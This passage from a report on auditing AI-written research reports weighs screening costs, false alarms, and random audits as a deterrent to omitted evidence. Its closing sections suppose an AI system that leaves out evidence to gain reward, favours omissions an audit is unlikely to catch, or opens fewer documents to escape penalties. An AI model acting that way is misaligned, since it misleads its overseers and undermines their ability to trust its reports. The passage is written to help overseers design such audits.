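| | Random sample of 150 | Model reads all 740 |
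|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 5 | 5 |
| Model cost | $0 | $37 |
| Relevant documents found, out of 20 | 4 on average | 18 |
| Chance of finding one decisive document | 20% | 88% |

The Redgrave figures don't show that the model has better judgement than people. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) points out that human reviewers had the final say in the older process but not in the model's, and the difference in effectiveness essentially vanishes when both processes follow the same rule. The model's advantage in this audit is that it can read all 740 documents for less than half an hour of a specialist's time costs.

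This means the specialist can also discard relevant documents that the model found. If the specialist wrongly dismisses 30% of them, only about 12 or 13 of the 18 finds remain. Pace and Zakaras cite a study in which seven teams of lawyers, with similar training and the same instructions, marked between 23% and 54% of the same groups of documents as relevant. The specialist should therefore apply the written materiality rule to each flag, and a second person should check any large trial that the specialist dismisses.

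Once a model has read everything, a specialist tests its screening by reading a random 150 of the 679 documents it rejected. If none is relevant, up to 11 relevant documents could still remain among the rejects, which is hardly better than 13. That limit depends on the sizes of the sample and the pile, not on the model's skill. The sample is more useful for showing what kind of document the model misses. If it includes a trial in Japanese that the model misread, the auditor can correct the instructions and screen all 740 documents again for another $37.

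A second model from another company can also screen the 740 documents. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol at half the price of Opus 5.5, so this would cost $18.50. The second model may miss some of the same things as the first, so it doesn't replace the human sample. The correction based on selection probabilities is unnecessary here, because a model that can read all 800 documents can score each one and take the average.

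A second search is the first check on the list that can find documents the agent's own queries never returned. Forty web searches cost $0.40. The model calls cost more because the agent resends everything it has read so far with each one. Over 100 calls, that would cost about $150 at full price, but caching the repeated text reduces the cost of the whole run to about $13. If the search returns 400 new documents, screening them costs another $20. The five human hours cover a librarian's help with the queries and a specialist's check of about 33 flags.

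The opposing model comes last because it can use what the other checks found. It reads the 60 opened documents and the 94 that the two screenings flagged, then submits up to ten objections, and the first system answers each one. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's more expensive model, this costs about $30. The judge needs about two hours. The opposing model gives the judge an argument about whether the report's conclusions still hold given the omissions, but it adds no documents unless it runs its own searches.

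### What false alarms cost

About 43 of the 61 flags in the first screening are false. Checking those takes the specialist 3.6 hours and costs about $360, nearly ten times as much as the screening itself. Using the cheapest model can therefore cost more overall. Claude Haiku 5.5 would read the 740 documents for 93 cents, $36 less than Opus 5.5. But if Opus 5.5 raised five fewer false alarms, it would save 25 minutes of the specialist's time, worth $42.

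A flag also takes less time to check if it names the missing fact. Flags from Fox and colleagues' pipeline do this, but flags from their single prompt don't. A physician on their team worked through 70 items in 58 minutes, so one minute per named fact is a reasonable guess. Suppose rereading a whole note takes ten minutes and 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission.

| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
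| Model cost | $46 | $450 |
| Flags to check | 123 | 71 |
| Cost of checking | $2,057 | $118 |
| Omissions flagged | 74 | 49 |
| Total cost per omission flagged | $28 | $12 |

The pipeline's model calls cost ten times as much as the single prompt's, but its total cost per flagged omission is less than half as much. The single prompt's total also leaves out the cost of labelling the complete notes needed to set its cut-off. However, the single prompt flags 50% more omissions, which may matter more when an omission could injure someone.

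Too many flags can also make the important ones hard to find. Grossman and Cormack describe an airline antitrust case in which one defendant handed over 3.5 million documents. These included 97% of the relevant documents, but only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million were relevant, so the other side had to look through about five irrelevant documents for every useful one. A developer who receives hundreds of supposed omissions from an auditor has the same problem.

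### Choosing checks by stakes and pool size

A check is worth running if

*p × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that it finds an omission that would change the decision and that earlier checks missed, *L* is the loss from making the wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of the check. The second search costs $533, including five hours of human time. If a wrong decision would cost the hospital $50,000, the search is worthwhile as long as it has more than about a 1% chance of preventing one. If the report is only background for a staff seminar and a mistake would cost $1,000, that chance would have to exceed 53%.

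Nobody knows *p* exactly, so an overseer needs a simpler rule for everyday use:

- If the decision is easy to reverse, read the log and compare the opened documents with the report.
- If a mistake would be expensive, also have a model read every unopened document and a specialist check the flags.
- If a mistake could injure people or would be hard to undo, run all six checks.

The size of the pool determines who should read it. A specialist can read 100 unopened documents in just over three hours, so a small pool needs no sampling. For anything from 100 to about 10,000 documents, a model should read them all. Opus 5.5 would read 10,000 for $500, but if it flagged documents at the same rate, a specialist would need nearly 70 hours to check them. The auditor should therefore tell the model to flag only what the materiality rule covers. For larger pools, a cheap model can read the documents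 first. Haiku 5.5 would read 100,000 for $125, and Opus 5.5 could then reread the 8,200 or so that it flagged for $410. If the question depends on the open web, the overseer should set aside money for a second search, however many documents the first one returned.

The auditor should stop as soon as a check finds an omission that reverses the recommendation, because finishing the checks on a report that is about to change wastes effort. The auditor then sends the report back to the system and starts the audit again with the new log.

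Otherwise, the auditor can stop when the next check no longer seems worth the effort. Grossman and Cormack's test for legal review is to continue until very few of the top-ranked remaining documents are relevant, and those few are neither new nor important.

### Random audits as a deterrent

Few overseers will spend $2,160 on every report. Auditing one in ten, chosen at random, reduces the average cost to $216 per report. This can also improve the unaudited reports if the risk of an audit discourages omissions.

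Suppose that leaving out a piece of evidence brings a gain *g*, auditors check a share *a* of reports, and an audit catches a share *d* of omissions. Omission doesn't pay if the penalty *P* satisfies

*a × d × P > g*

If auditors check a tenth of reports and catch 37% of the omissions in them, as the single prompt did with clinical notes, they catch 3.7% of all omissions (0.1 × 0.37). To deter omissions, the penalty must therefore exceed 27 times the gain from leaving something out.

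| Share of reports audited | Share of omissions an audit catches | Chance of catching an omission | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37% | 37% | 2.7 times the gain |
| 10% | 88% | 8.8% | 11 times |
| 10% | 37% | 3.7% | 27 times |
| 10% | 7% | 0.7% | 143 times |

The last row uses the single prompt's detection rate for facts that still appear elsewhere in the note. A system that understood the audit would favour omissions that are hard to catch, so a penalty based on the average detection rate would be too low.

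False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalise honest reports too. If auditors penalised every flag and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete reports, only the difference between 37% and 6.2% would discourage omission, and the penalty would have to exceed 32 times the gain. Having a specialist confirm each flag first costs about $8 and prevents most of these wrongful penalties.

The random selection of reports to audit has to take place after the system delivers them, and nobody who runs the system should be able to predict it. Auditors can choose high-stakes reports more often, as long as every report has some chance of selection.

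For a model in training, a penalty is a deduction from the reward it is trained to maximise. Suppose graders give one-sided reports an extra point because they sound more convincing. If developers audit one report in ten at random, they would catch 37 of every 1,000 reports with an omission, and would have to deduct more than 27 points from each to outweigh the extra point on average. The other 963 would keep their extra point. Such rare, large deductions are an erratic signal, and the model might learn to avoid some irrelevant feature that the 37 reports happen to share. Developers can do better by auditing every training report, which reduces the necessary deduction to 2.7 points. If they already know which documents in an archive are relevant, they can count the omissions directly, so a deduction slightly larger than the gain is enough.

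Deterring an AI system differs from deterring a person in several ways. A person may obey a rule to avoid a penalty that is never imposed, whereas a deduction affects a model only when training changes its weights. Catching a deployed model with fixed weights doesn't change its later reports unless the developer retrains or replaces it. A threat also can't deter neglect, because the system isn't weighing a gain against a risk, although training on the audit's findings may still correct the habit. A penalty that covers only the documents a system opened gives it a reason to open fewer.

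Companies fit the comparison better. The penalty might be a refund, damages set by contract, publication of the failure or the loss of a certificate. If a company saves $20 per report by skipping searches for harm, the penalty must exceed $540, which a contract could easily specify. But if a favourable report is worth $1 million to a supplement manufacturer, the penalty must exceed $27 million, which may be more than the company that wrote the report could pay. In that case, the overseer has to audit more reports or use better checks.

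A company that habitually leaves out evidence is also much easier to catch than one that does it once. If auditors have a 3.7% chance of catching each omission, their chance of catching at least one passes 50% after 19 omissions and 95% after 80. A contract can require the company to pay for an audit of every report for a year after the first confirmed omission. At $2,160 per audit, 1,000 reports would cost the company more than $2 million.
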